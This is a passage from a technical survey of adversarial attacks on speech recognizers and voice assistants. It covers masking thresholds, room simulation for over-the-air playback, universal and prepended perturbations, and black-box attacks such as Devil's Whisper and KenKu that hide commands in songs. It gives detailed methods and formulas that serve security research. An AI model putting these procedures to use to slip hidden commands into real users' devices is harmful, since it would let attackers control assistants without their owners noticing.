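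*On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) shows that small perturbations can shift the scores of a network that predicts speech quality. An attack that uses such a network to limit its own noise may therefore produce a perturbation that scores well but that listeners can still hear.

### Newer constraints

Attacks still usually account for human hearing with masking thresholds, although the penalty for exceeding them varies. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) squares each excess over the threshold, so one bin that is 10 dB too loud adds as much to the penalty as 100 bins that are 1 dB too loud. With a plain hinge loss, it would add only as much as ten such bins. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026), a method for protecting voices from cloning, offers a fully masked setting and a relaxed one that gives stronger protection but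 somewhat lower audio quality.

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) tests attacks on software that removes noise from speech, with tolerances that let the perturbation exceed the masking threshold by 0 to 40 dB. At 40 dB, the perturbation can have 10,000 times the power of a barely masked sound. Calling an attack "psychoacoustic" therefore gives little indication of how well it is hidden, so a paper should also report the tolerance and the results of a listening test.

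Some attacks add no noise. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* alters the features of speech and rebuilds the sound with a vocoder, a program that turns features into a waveform. Its loss includes a perceptual term that compares the result with the clean recording. Removing this term lowered the audio's score on an automatic quality measure and also made the attack cause fewer errors, probably because the term keeps the features within the range that a vocoder can turn into speech. This result is unusual because making an attack harder to hear usually weakens it, but the quality was measured by an automatic score, not by listeners.

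An attacker can also choose a recording that makes the perturbation less noticeable. In *Disappeared Command*, Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022) first compute a sound that recognizers transcribe as the command, then search for music that masks it. The music made the command harder to hear but lowered the success rate on commercial services from 82% to 69%. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (2026) also selects suitable music and adds a loss based on what listeners pay attention to. The perturbation no longer has to be inaudible, because a person absorbed in a song may hear an odd sound and think nothing of it.

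Keeping a perturbation below the threshold of hearing also makes it vulnerable, because a defender can remove inaudible sound without listeners noticing. *Dompteur* (2021) found that removing it forces attackers to use audible perturbations.

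## Surviving loudspeakers, rooms and live speech

A perturbation just below the threshold of hearing is so faint that even small changes to the audio can ruin it, and playing a recording aloud causes large ones. A perturbation usually has to be louder to survive playback, so listeners often hear it.

### What playback does to a signal

Loudspeakers and microphones carry only part of the frequency range, so anything the attacker adds outside it is lost. Attackers therefore filter the sound while they compute the perturbation. Yakura and Sakuma, in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, kept their perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where they saw less distortion. Protopopov, in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, allowed 50 to 8,000 Hz and applied the filter twice, once for the loudspeaker and once for the microphone.

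Both devices also add electronic noise, and the room adds background sound. The timing changes too, because the attacker does not control when the recording starts. If the recognizer starts a new frame every 160 samples, the frames can fall in 160 different positions relative to the perturbation, but an ordinary search covers only one of them.

Echoes are usually the hardest part. Sound reaches the microphone directly and also by way of the walls, floor and furniture. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further arrives about 10 milliseconds later, which is a whole frame step. The room impulse response h lists how strongly a single click would arrive after each delay. If the loudspeaker plays x, the microphone records approximately

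y[n] = Σ h[k] · x[n − k], summed over k = 0, …, M − 1

where M is the length of the response in samples. This is the convolution x ∗ h. Suppose the direct sound arrives at full strength and one echo follows two samples later at half strength, so h = (1, 0, 0.5). If the loudspeaker plays the samples 4, 2, 0, 0, the microphone records 4, 2, 2, 1.

Real room responses are much longer. Reverberation time is the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. *Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) lists reverberation times of 0.64 to 0.80 seconds for an office, a meeting room and a lecture room. At 16,000 samples a second, that is more than 10,000 samples, so every frame contains echoes of dozens of earlier ones. Moving the microphone or a chair changes the response h, so predicting it exactly is practically impossible.

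If the attacker knew h, the echoes would be easy to handle. Each recorded sample is a weighted sum of played samples, so the derivative of y[n] with respect to x[m] is h[n − m]. Schönherr and colleagues added the convolution as a network layer before Kaldi's feature extraction, and the gradient passes through it to the waveform.

### Averaging the loss over many rooms

An attacker who does not know the room can look for a perturbation that works in many rooms. If H is a collection of impulse responses and L is the loss for the target t, the problem becomes

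minimize E[ L((x + δ) ∗ h, t) ] over h drawn from H, subject to the largest sample of δ ≤ ε

E stands for the average. Suppose one perturbation has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 7 in three rooms, and another has a loss of 0.9 in each. The first has a much lower loss in two of the rooms, but its average is 2.4, so the search selects the second.

This method, called expectation over transformation, comes from research on images. Its best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle from almost every angle, because the search had averaged over many views of the turtle. In audio, the search averages over impulse responses instead.

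Attackers can use recorded or simulated impulse responses. The usual simulation treats each wall as a mirror, so a reflection seems to come from a copy of the loudspeaker behind the wall. Schönherr and colleagues use ten randomly drawn numbers to describe a box-shaped room: three for its size, three each for the positions of the loudspeaker and the microphone, and one for the reverberation time.

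Computing the average over every room at every step would be slow, so most attacks approximate it. Qin and colleagues drew new random rooms at each step, while Schönherr and colleagues kept the same room for ten steps. Protopopov summed the loss over more than 700 rooms at every step, which partly explains why the attack took so long to compute.

Qin and colleagues tested the method on Lingvo with 100 LibriSpeech recordings. They computed the perturbations with 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others. They first searched for a small perturbation that worked in one random room, then slightly raised the limit on its largest sample and looked for a version that worked in ten random rooms at once.

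| Recording | Exact transcripts in simulated rooms | Word error rate | Listeners who heard noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 31% | 15.4% | 6% |
| Masked perturbation | 0% | – | – |
| Robust perturbation | 63% | 14.5% | 100% |
| Robust and masked perturbation | 50% | 23.0% | 83% |

An exact transcript matches the original text for unaltered speech and the attacker's target for the adversarial examples. Relaxing the limit a little further raised the robust version's success rate to 65%. Lingvo produced exact transcripts about twice as often for the robust examples as for unaltered speech, probably because the attack had adapted them to these rooms.

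The combined version starts from a robust perturbation and adds the masking penalty, which destroyed the robustness of 19% of the examples. The 50% success rate seems to describe only the other 81%. If so, about 40% of all attempts succeeded.

Qin and colleagues computed the masking threshold from the recording before it entered the room. This is reasonable because a room changes the recording and the perturbation by about the same factor at each frequency, so the recording still masks roughly the same sounds after playback. The perturbations were audible because they had to exceed the threshold to keep working. In direct comparisons, listeners found the combined version less distorted than the merely robust one 91% of the time, but they picked out the clean original 89% of the time.

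The simulation included echoes but no background noise or real loudspeaker. Qin and colleagues say that their examples do not yet work fully over the air.

### Tests with real loudspeakers

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) presented the first targeted attack of this kind to work through the air. They hid commands for Kaldi in songs, altering each song until Kaldi's network produced nearly the same sequence of states for it as for the spoken command. To prepare the song for playback, they added random noise during the search but did not simulate echoes.

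Yakura and Sakuma attacked DeepSpeech. They combined their frequency filter F with 615 recorded impulse responses and random noise w:

minimize E[ L((x + F(δ)) ∗ h + w, t) + c‖δ‖ ] over h and w

Schönherr and colleagues used simulated rooms in their attack on Kaldi, and Protopopov combined simulated rooms with filters and random time shifts to attack wav2vec 2.0. The attacker had full access to the model in all four cases.

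| Attack | Target phrase | Distance | Success | Audibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 or 12 words | 1.5 m | 60–96% of the words | SNR 1.3–1.7 dB; 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal |
| Yakura and Sakuma | 2 or 3 words | 0.5 m | 10 of 10 plays | SNR 0.2–13.4 dB; 32–56% noticed something abnormal |
| Schönherr and colleagues | – | 1–6 m | At most 5 of 20 examples; 2 of 20 with hearing thresholds | Segmental SNR 3.2–7.7 dB; 5.5–11.5 dB with hearing thresholds |
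| Protopopov | One phrase | – | 4 of 10 plays | Heard as noise |

Segmental SNR is the average of the SNRs of many short stretches.

The success rates measure different things. Yuan and colleagues counted the share of words that Kaldi transcribed correctly. Their 12-word command was "Okay google call one one zero one one nine one two zero", and one wrong digit would make it fail. A score of 60% means about seven correct words per play on average, and there may have been no play that produced the whole command. The best loudspeaker reached 96%, so some plays must have produced it in full.

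Yakura and Sakuma required exact matches but selected their examples by playing them. For each combination of music and phrase, they tested 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours. They reported the quietest version that worked every time, both through a loudspeaker and through an FM radio. A version with a true success rate of 90% would still succeed in all 20 plays 12% of the time, so a few of the perfect scores may be partly due to luck. An attacker who accepts a success rate of at least 50% can use a quieter perturbation, with an SNR of 4.2 to 14.6 dB.

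*Imperio* played each example five times and counted those that Kaldi could transcribe without error. The best result was five of 20, in a laboratory with a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds and the loudspeaker about three metres away. The counts in the lecture room, the meeting room and the office were two, one and one. Schönherr and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only one good example and can compute a batch and keep the most robust. That is fair, but at these rates the batch has to be large, and computing an example for ten seconds of audio took up to 80 minutes.

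Blocking the direct path made the attack even harder. With the loudspeaker under a table, no example worked in the lecture room or the meeting room. With the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open, one of the 20 examples worked.

### Which preparations matter

Yakura and Sakuma repeated the "hello world" attack with parts of their method switched off. None of the three techniques worked alone. The only pair that worked was the filter and noise, but it needed a perturbation louder than the music, with an SNR of about −4 dB. Adding the impulse responses raised the SNR to 9.3 dB for a Bach cello suite and 11.8 dB for a pop song. Noise without simulated echoes can therefore make a perturbation robust by forcing it to be strong, as in CommanderSong, but simulating echoes as well achieves the same result with a much quieter one.

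Protopopov's tests support this. With every step included, four of ten plays produced the exact phrase, compared with two without the frequency filter, one without the time shifts and none without the simulated rooms. The differences between four, two and one could easily be due to chance. The simulated rooms clearly mattered, though, since the word error rate was 9% with them and 87% without them.

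Simulating more of the echo helps in rooms with a lot of echo. Schönherr and colleagues compared simulated room responses of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second, with ones of 8,192, about half a second. At a reverberation time of 0.65 seconds, the longer responses cut the word error rate from 92% to 69%. But they also made the perturbation louder, lowering the segmental SNR from 7.6 to 3.2 dB.

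An attacker does not seem to need access to the target room. Schönherr and colleagues compared a version of the attack for arbitrary rooms with one adapted to their laboratory, and concluded that the general version was clearly better. It had lower word error rates for speech, music and birdsong, but by their test for a real attack, a perfect transcript, each version succeeded with six of 60 examples.

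The effect of masking is less clear. Protopopov found, to his surprise, that penalizing audible sound improved the attack from no successes in ten plays to four. But the program raised the penalty only after the example worked in every simulated room, so the search for the higher-penalty version also took longer, 11.5 hours instead of one. The extra time may explain the improvement better than the masking does. In *Imperio*, hearing thresholds weakened the attack. For the two shorter response lengths, they reduced the number of successful examples from five to zero.

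Attacks may be able to survive playback without using simulated rooms. In *Towards Robust Speech-to-Text Adversarial Attack*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2021) keep the altered signal statistically close to ordinary speech recordings, many of which already contain echoes and noise. Their examples for DeepSpeech survived four consecutive playbacks, compared with three for Yakura and Sakuma's method and none for Carlini and Wagner's.

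An attacker who only wants to cause errors has a much easier task, because it hardly matters that echoes may change which errors occur. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, smartphones recorded speech from a loudspeaker at a fixed volume. The word error rate was 7.45% for the unaltered speech and 78.23% for the altered version.

### What listeners notice, and what other recognizers hear

At an SNR of 1.5 dB, the perturbation has about 84% of the song's amplitude, and unsurprisingly, most people noticed something in CommanderSong. When Yuan and colleagues fed the songs to Kaldi as files, the attack worked at SNRs of 14 to 18.6 dB, and only 15% to 28% of listeners noticed anything abnormal, depending on the type of music.

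None of the 204 participants identified any word of the commands in either version. For the songs made for playback, 40% blamed the loudspeaker or radio for the noise, and only 2.2% thought it came from the song itself. Yakura and Sakuma's listeners compared one clip to a bad Skype connection. People are used to poor sound, so they can hear a perturbation without suspecting a command.

The song also contributes to the command that the recognizer detects. When Yuan and colleagues used silence instead of a song, the result sounded much like the spoken command. When they played only the difference between the altered song and the original, the recognizer did not detect the command. They infer that the perturbation combines with speech sounds already in the music. This would explain why Yakura and Sakuma could use a quieter perturbation for the pop song, which has a singer, than for the cello.

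Yuan and colleagues also tested their songs on recognizers they had not designed them for. Two products of the Chinese company iFLYTEK, a transcription service and a voice keyboard for phones, recognized "open the door" and "good night" every time. The service received the files directly, and the keyboard picked them up from a loudspeaker. For "airplane mode on", the service scored 66%, presumably because it got two of the three words right, and the keyboard scored zero. The keyboard also recognized "open the door" from a YouTube video played up to half a metre away.

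DeepSpeech recognized none of the commands. Yuan and colleagues then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ten of the songs until DeepSpeech transcribed the commands too. Kaldi still recognized the commands from the files. One recording can therefore fool two very different recognizers if the attacker has access to both.

Three short commands are little evidence of transfer in general. Yuan and colleagues also found that the more noise they prepared for, the more the altered song's features resembled those of the spoken command. At an SNR below 2 dB, the songs may have worked on iFLYTEK's products simply because they were fairly close to real speech.

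### When the attacker does not know the words

So far the attacker has chosen the recording and computed a perturbation to fit it. When a person is talking live, the attacker knows neither the words nor the moment they begin. The voice and the perturbation also come from different places, so the microphone receives

x ∗ h₁ + δ ∗ h₂

where h₁ describes the path from the speaker's mouth and h₂ the path from the loudspeaker. Their relative loudness depends on the distances. If the attacker planned for equal distances but the loudspeaker is four times as far away as the person, the perturbation arrives about 12 dB weaker than intended. The attacker can't hide it below the masking threshold either, because that threshold depends on what the person says.

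A universal perturbation removes the need to know the words. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, computed one for DeepSpeech from 5,000 recordings:

1. Add the current perturbation to the next recording. If the transcript is already wrong enough, go on to the next.
2. Otherwise, find a small extra change that makes it wrong enough, by raising the CTC loss of the original transcript.
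3. Add this change to the perturbation and cut off any sample that exceeds the limit.
4. Repeat until the perturbation works on the desired share of a separate set of recordings.

"Wrong enough" means that turning the original transcript into the new one takes character edits equal to more than half the original's length. The perturbation achieved this on 89% of new recordings when its peak was 32 dB below the speech's peak (about 2.4% of the speech's peak), and on 56% at −42 dB. It also affected a different recognizer, based on WaveNet, but less strongly, succeeding on 42% of recordings at −32 dB and 63% at −30 dB.

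Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech output any sentence they chose with a perturbation of about the same peak level, but only for one recording at a time. Neekhara and colleagues could not choose the output with their universal perturbation. They also fed the files directly to the model, and the nine-second perturbation always started at the first sample. Vadillo and Santana's listening test suggests that a universal perturbation can be audible even with a peak 32 dB down, especially in quiet recordings.

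Cao, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Towards targeted audio-agnostic adversarial attacks to end-to-end ASR models*, showed that a universal perturbation can also produce a chosen transcript. They found such perturbations for three types of recognizer trained on LibriSpeech: an encoder-decoder model, a recurrent neural network transducer and a CTC model. The perturbations worked even on speech that was not used to find them.

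### Short sounds that need no exact timing

A universal perturbation may still fail if it starts at the wrong moment. In 2020, Li, Wu and colleagues, in *AdvPulse*, addressed this with a sound of about half a second that can start at any point during the speech. They averaged the loss over many recordings x and many random delays τ:

minimize E[ L(x[n] + δ[n − τ], y) ] over x and τ

Here y is the label the attacker wants. The delay is another unknown to average over, like the room. The search also included echoes, noise and the limits of loudspeakers.

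Li and colleagues could not rely on masking, so they disguised the pulse by penalizing differences from an everyday sound, such as birdsong, a car horn, a phone notification or ventilation noise. The pulse can then be audible without being suspicious if the sound fits the place; for example, birdsong outside a window is a better disguise than a car horn in a meeting room.

In tests on a model that recognizes a few spoken commands and another that identifies speakers, the attack succeeded 89.6% of the time indoors and 76.0% of the time inside vehicles with engine and road noise. But both models choose one label from a fixed list for a whole clip, so a half-second pulse can outweigh the rest of the audio. A speech recognizer that transcribes every word would normally still transcribe the speech before and after the pulse.

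Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, extended the approach to full transcripts by playing a sound of about one second before the speech. Earlier prepended sounds had worked only on Whisper, in digital tests and for a single purpose each. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on 13 open-source recognizers, including CTC and encoder-decoder models, and gave it three possible aims:

| Aim | Direct input | Through the air |
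|---|---|---|
| Insert chosen words before the real speech | 97.6% success | 91.5% success |
| Replace the whole transcript with a chosen one | 93.4% success | 89.5% success |
| Cause as many errors as possible | Word error rate of 118% | – |

These figures are averages over the models. Inserting words can do more harm than it might seem, because the rest of the transcript is still correct and readers have no reason to doubt it. If a note-taking program summarizes a meeting, a false first sentence can change how it interprets the rest.

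The results are much better than those of the earlier playback attacks, even though the attacker does not know what the person will say. One likely reason is that the sound does not have to overlap with speech. During that second the attacker controls almost all the audio the recognizer receives, and does not have to keep a song or a sentence intact. As with AdvPulse, the sound is plainly audible and is disguised by its resemblance to a notification tone, a horn or ventilation noise.

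Liu and colleagues call the attack free of synchronization. It needs no alignment with the speech, but the sound has to come first in the audio that the recognizer processes. In a long meeting, an attacker could repeat the sound until it falls at the start of a new stretch of audio. With a voice assistant, the attacker may have very little time between the wake word and the command. An attacker could also predict the next moment of speech and compute a perturbation for it in time, but researchers have mainly tried this as a way to protect conversations from eavesdropping software.

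## Attacking commercial speech services without access to the model

Google, Microsoft and Amazon do not publish the models behind their speech services, so an attacker cannot compute gradients through them. The attacker can instead send a service many slightly different recordings and learn from its responses. Another method is to compute the adversarial example on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the service. An attacker can also combine the two methods, using a limited number of queries to make the surrogate behave more like the service.

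An attack depends heavily on what the service returns. An open-source recognizer gives a probability for every symbol in every frame, but a commercial service usually returns the transcript and at most a confidence score. *KenKu* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that services have begun to hide that score too.

### Searching by trial and error

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. Their target was a small network that recognizes single words such as "yes", "no" and "stop" in one-second clips. The attack works as follows:

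1. Make many copies of the recording and add random noise to some samples of each.
2. Send every copy to the model and score it by the probability of the word the attacker wants.
3. Pick pairs of copies, favouring those with high scores, and combine samples from both into a new copy.
4. Occasionally add a little more noise to the new copies, and return to step 2 until the model outputs the chosen word.

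The noise affected only the lowest eight of each sample's 16 bits, so it changed no sample by more than about 255 on a scale that reaches 32,767. The attack succeeded within 500 rounds for 87% of 4,500 combinations of recording and target word. When 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips, they chose the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time.

Alzantot and colleagues counted rounds rather than queries. Each round needs one query per copy, so 500 rounds with 20 copies, for example, would take 10,000 queries. They chose a genetic algorithm partly because they believed gradients could not pass through the feature extraction. Carlini and Wagner showed at about the same time that gradients can, but a genetic algorithm is still useful when the attacker has no gradients.

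A sentence is much harder to find by chance than one word from a short list. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, attacked DeepSpeech, scoring each copy with the CTC loss for the target phrase. They also made the search add noise more often whenever the best score stopped improving. Near the target, only a few changes in the right places still help, so once the transcript was within two character edits, the attack switched to estimating the gradient:

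slope for sample i ≈ (loss after raising sample i by h − loss before) / h

Estimating the slope for one audio sample takes one query. A five-second recording has 80,000 samples, so a full gradient would take 80,000 queries. Taori and colleagues instead estimated the slope for 100 randomly chosen samples in each round.

In a test on 100 recordings, each with a target phrase of two common words, the attack produced the exact phrase for 22% within 1,000 rounds and for 35% within 3,000. At 100 queries a round, 3,000 rounds take 300,000 queries, which for a five-second clip means submitting more than 17 days of audio.

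The paper also reports that the output was 89% similar to the target, which overstates how close the attack came. The final transcripts were 2.3 character edits from the target on average, but the similarity formula divides this by the length of the original transcript, not the target. The two figures imply that the originals were about 21 characters long. A target of two common words has perhaps 11 characters, and dividing by 11 would give a similarity of about 79%.

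The attack is only loosely black-box, because it needs the model's scores for every character in every frame. Without those scores, an attacker has no gradient to follow, the same problem that the word error rate posed for Houdini.

Occam, an attack from 2021, needs only the final text that the service returns. It looks for the smallest perturbation that still makes the service return the command. The function it minimizes jumps where the transcript changes, so Occam uses a search method that does not require a smooth function. It also splits the large problem into smaller ones and solves them in coordination. Occam achieved a 100% success rate on speech and speaker recognition services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. The average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 14.2 dB, so the perturbation had about a fifth of the recording's amplitude.

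Hiding the scores therefore does not protect a service. A provider can still make the search slow and conspicuous by limiting queries per second. Querying a smart speaker is also awkward, because the attacker would have to play every attempt aloud.

### Combining a public model with queries

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) assumed that a company's online transcription service resembles the recognizer in its voice assistant. They computed examples that worked when submitted to the service as audio files, then played those examples to the device. This avoided most of the playback that developing the examples on the device would have required.

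Devil's Whisper builds on the CommanderSong method, which hides commands for Kaldi in songs. Google's service recognized only fragments of the commands, such as "Hey Google". Combining each gradient with those of earlier steps made the search steadier and the examples more likely to work on other systems. With this change, examples computed on Kaldi alone worked for 16 of 50 combinations of command and service.

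Those 16 included all ten commands on Google's model for telephone calls but none on its model for voice commands. The Kaldi model was trained on telephone speech, which probably explains the difference. An attack may therefore transfer well if the surrogate resembles the target, but the attacker usually can't know in advance whether it does.

To depend less on luck, Chen and colleagues trained a second, smaller surrogate for each service. They did not try to copy the whole service, only its behaviour on ten commands:

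1. Synthesize the commands in several voices, and vary the speed and background noise.
2. Send these recordings to the service, and keep those that it transcribes correctly and with high confidence.
3. Train the small model on them, together with several hours of ordinary speech.
4. Alter a song using gradients from the large Kaldi model, then continue from the result using the small model, and alternate between the two.
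5. Check the song against the service from time to time, more often once some words of the command appear in the transcript.

Services differ in how much noise or speed they tolerate, so the recordings that pass step 2 carry information about the service. Preparing the training data took about 1,500 queries per service, or 150 per command, plus the checks in step 5.

In October 2019, this produced working examples for 44 of the 50 combinations. All six failures were on Amazon's transcription service, which also failed to recognize some of the plain synthetic commands. When played aloud, the examples worked for 49 of 50 commands on Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana, Amazon Echo and a simulated IBM device. Examples from Kaldi alone worked for 13 commands.

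The resulting 98% success rate is the share of commands that the device carried out at least twice in up to 30 plays. In a separate comparison with eight commands, the examples worked in 46 of 80 plays with the loudspeaker 5 to 15 cm from the device. The attack also worked at greater distances, including 2 metres for one command to an Echo.

Both surrogates seem to be necessary. When Chen and colleagues trained a single surrogate with about 5,100 queries, its examples worked for only one of four commands on Google's service. Alternating between two public models, neither trained on the service's answers, also worked for one of four. The full method succeeded with all ten commands tested, although four commands are a small sample for the comparison.

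About 16% of listeners thought they heard someone talking in the altered songs, and none recognized more than half of a command on first hearing. When a spoken command was simply mixed into the song, loud enough for the device to respond about as often, 43% of listeners recognized more than half of the command. But only 17.5% took the altered songs for normal music, and most heard noise.

Apple offered no transcription service to query, so Chen and colleagues tested Siri with seven examples made for other companies' assistants. In January 2019, Siri recognized the commands in all seven. From July, the examples no longer worked. Siri also ignored seven of eight songs with an ordinary spoken command mixed in, so the researchers suspect that Apple had changed it to disregard speech over music.

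### Matching the features of a command

KenKu needs neither a surrogate recognizer nor estimated gradients. Most recognizers extract similar features, so Wu and colleagues alter a song until its features resemble those of a spoken command. If x is the song, y a synthetic recording of the command and MFCC the feature extraction, the attack is to

minimize ‖MFCC(x + δ) − MFCC(y)‖ + λ‖δ‖

A small weight λ makes the features match closely, and a large one keeps the perturbation quiet. The attacker uses queries only to choose λ for each service and to check the results. A binary search between 10 and 100 takes about seven steps to find λ to the nearest whole number, so testing ten commands at each step would take about 70 queries. Computing an example takes about 30 seconds, compared with half an hour or more for the earlier attacks.

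Wu and colleagues confirmed their results in 2023 and tested older attacks on the same five services. The older attacks included NI-Occam, a query-free variant of Occam for voice assistants. The table shows how many of ten commands worked when submitted as audio files.

| Attack | Google | Microsoft | Alibaba | Tencent | iFLYTEK | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, computed on DeepSpeech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
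| NI-Occam | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9.7 dB |
| Devil's Whisper | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9.2 dB |
| KenKu | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12.0 dB |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks. NI-Occam was designed for playback, and Devil's Whisper had to do without the confidence scores it originally used to select training data. The companies may also have added protection against attacks they knew about. Even so, the table is good evidence that attacks that match features transfer better than attacks optimized for one network.

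KenKu probably works so widely because the altered song contains features close to those that recognizers measure in the spoken command. Only 16.4% of listeners heard someone talking, and 1.6% recognized the command on first hearing. About 44% took the altered songs for normal music, compared with 83% for unaltered songs.

The songs, played aloud to Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa, worked in 60% of cases from 10 cm, 50% from 30 cm and 16.7% from 1 metre. A song counted as working if at least one of three plays succeeded. The researchers activated the assistants by hand, so the songs did not have to trigger the wake word detector. Devil's Whisper worked in 40% of cases from 30 cm, a difference of only three cases out of 30 (ten commands on each of three assistants).

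Wu and colleagues also tested two older methods for turning speech into noise. The feature inversion of Carlini, Mishra and colleagues and the reversed windows of Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues still worked for every command on all five services, years after their publication. The original study of reversed windows had no listener test, so Wu and colleagues ran one. They found that the method hid commands poorly, as 46% of people understood the command on first hearing and 71% after hearing it twice.

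### Why chosen transcripts rarely transfer

Attackers can often fool image classifiers using only a surrogate model. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that achieved a transfer rate above 90% on commercial image services with 800 queries, using simple images such as handwritten digits. Their own surrogate for speech reached 25% after more than six times as many queries.

Part of the reason is that every part of the transcript has to be right. If each of 20 characters had a 90% chance of transferring to another model, and the chances were independent, the whole phrase would transfer only 12% of the time. Very quiet perturbations can also fail after small changes to a model, as Pizarro and colleagues found when they changed only its number format.

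In their 2020 SoK survey, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues ran their own transfer experiments and concluded that attacks on speech models almost never transfer, even between models with the same design and training data. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah and colleagues, 2022) examined each stage of the recognizer for the causes and identified six factors that affect targeted transfer: input type, the use of MFCCs, recurrent layers, output type, vocabulary size and output sequence length.

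Several of these features distinguish speech recognizers from image classifiers. An image classifier typically has no recurrent layers and outputs a single label, while a speech recognizer must produce a long sequence. This suggests that the poor transfer depends on particular designs and could change if they do.

Olivier and colleagues found such a change the same year, in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. They tested self-supervised models such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. These models first learn from unlabelled audio, for example by predicting hidden parts of it, and then learn to transcribe. Targeted examples transferred between them with an accuracy of up to 80%, using perturbations far quieter than those in the table above (an SNR of 30 dB). Further experiments suggested that self-supervised training was the main cause.

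The two results are compatible. Separately trained recognizers can learn quite different features, but models that learn from similar unlabelled audio with similar objectives may have similar weaknesses. Companies rarely disclose how closely their training resembles that of public models, so neither result settles how exposed a particular commercial service is.

*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) continues work on attacks that need no queries. If targeted zero-query attacks become reliable, providers will no longer be able to defend against attacks by limiting or monitoring queries.

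### Causing errors without choosing them

Transfer is less of an obstacle for an attacker who only wants a wrong transcript, since different models don't have to make the same error. The Kenansville attack, which Abdullah and colleagues published in 2021, needs no surrogate network. It splits speech into components, such as frequencies, removes the weakest and puts the rest back together. Recognizers rely on these faint components, though people barely notice when they are missing.

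The attacker only has to find how much to remove. They can try a threshold, check whether the transcript is wrong, and halve the remaining range each time. Ten queries narrow the threshold to about a thousandth of the original range. The attack caused wrong transcripts in up to 100% of cases, and a listening study found no significant difference in how people perceived the original and altered audio. Because the attack exploits signal processing that many systems share, an example made for one system can also work on another.

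*Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR* (2024) also aims only at errors. Its criticism of earlier white-box attacks is that they need access to the model's internals, which is impractical. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an attack from 2026 with the same aim, which alters learned features of speech instead of the waveform. The attack uses two ready-made networks and leaves both unchanged. WavLM, the encoder E, turns the recording into features, and a vocoder V turns features back into sound:

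altered recording = V(E(x) + δ)

Here δ is a change to the features, limited in overall size to 10% of theirs. The attack feeds the rebuilt sound to Whisper-small, a public recognizer, and uses the gradient through the recognizer and the vocoder to adjust δ so that the correct transcript becomes less likely. The features describe speech sounds rather than individual audio samples, so other recognizers are more likely to respond the same way to the change.

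The feature attack raised the word error rate (WER) on Whisper-small from 4.75% to 75.4%. The same recordings gave a WER of 53.0% on Whisper-large, 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0 and 39.8% on HuBERT. Rebuilding the speech with the vocoder, without trying to cause errors, gave a WER of only 6.6% on Whisper-small, so the vocoder caused little of the increase. Some waveform attacks produced a slightly higher WER on Whisper-small, up to 79% among those that add noise throughout the recording, but they transferred less well to other models. The feature attack's WER on those models was on average 26.6 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's.

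The attacks were not equally audible, however. For each one, the researchers chose the setting that most degraded the surrogate's performance while keeping automatic quality scores above a minimum. Ten volunteers could not tell the feature attack's recordings from the originals in 86% of pairs, and their transcripts had a WER of 5.5%. The tests covered only open models, so the attack's effectiveness against commercial services is still unknown.

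### Real products and real attackers

An attack on a real product has to work when the attacker sees little more than the final transcript, can send only a limited number of queries, and often has to play the audio through a loudspeaker. The genetic attacks of 2018 meet none of these conditions. Occam needs only the final transcript, but its 100% success rate applies to services that receive audio files. Devil's Whisper and KenKu have worked on real voice assistants, mostly at close range and with several attempts.

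None of these methods helps an attacker who never sees any output, such as the caller in the SoK survey who wants to defeat telephone surveillance. That caller can't check whether the system transcribed a chosen sentence. Removing faint components of the audio is more promising, because the caller can find a suitable threshold using another recognizer and only needs the surveillance system to make mistakes.

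More recently, *Hearing Without Noticing?* (2026) tested its music-based attack on five commercial transcription services and three voice assistants. Results from 2019 or 2023 apply only to the models that companies ran at the time, and they can become outdated quickly, as Siri's change within six months shows.

There is no well-documented case of a criminal using an adversarial example against a commercial speech service. The published successful attacks were carried out by researchers, and Chen and colleagues informed the companies, as did Wu and colleagues. The unwanted commands that reached the public, such as the one in the Burger King advert, were ordinary speech.

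The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would leave a normal-looking command in the device's history, and the owner would probably blame a misheard remark or the television. Still, a criminal who can place a loudspeaker within a metre of someone's phone usually has simpler options than computing an adversarial song.

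## Attacks on speaker verification and identification

Speaker recognition systems determine who is speaking, for example when a bank lets customers log in by voice. Their output should depend on the voice and not the words, the reverse of speech recognition, so an attack on one kind of system doesn't automatically work on the other.

### From a recording to a score

After feature extraction, a neural network turns the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The list always has the same length, often a few hundred numbers, however long the recording is. Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, attacked a system of this kind. A customer enrols by recording a few phrases, and the system averages their embeddings into a voiceprint v. When someone later claims to be that customer, the system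 computes the embedding u of the new recording and compares the two:

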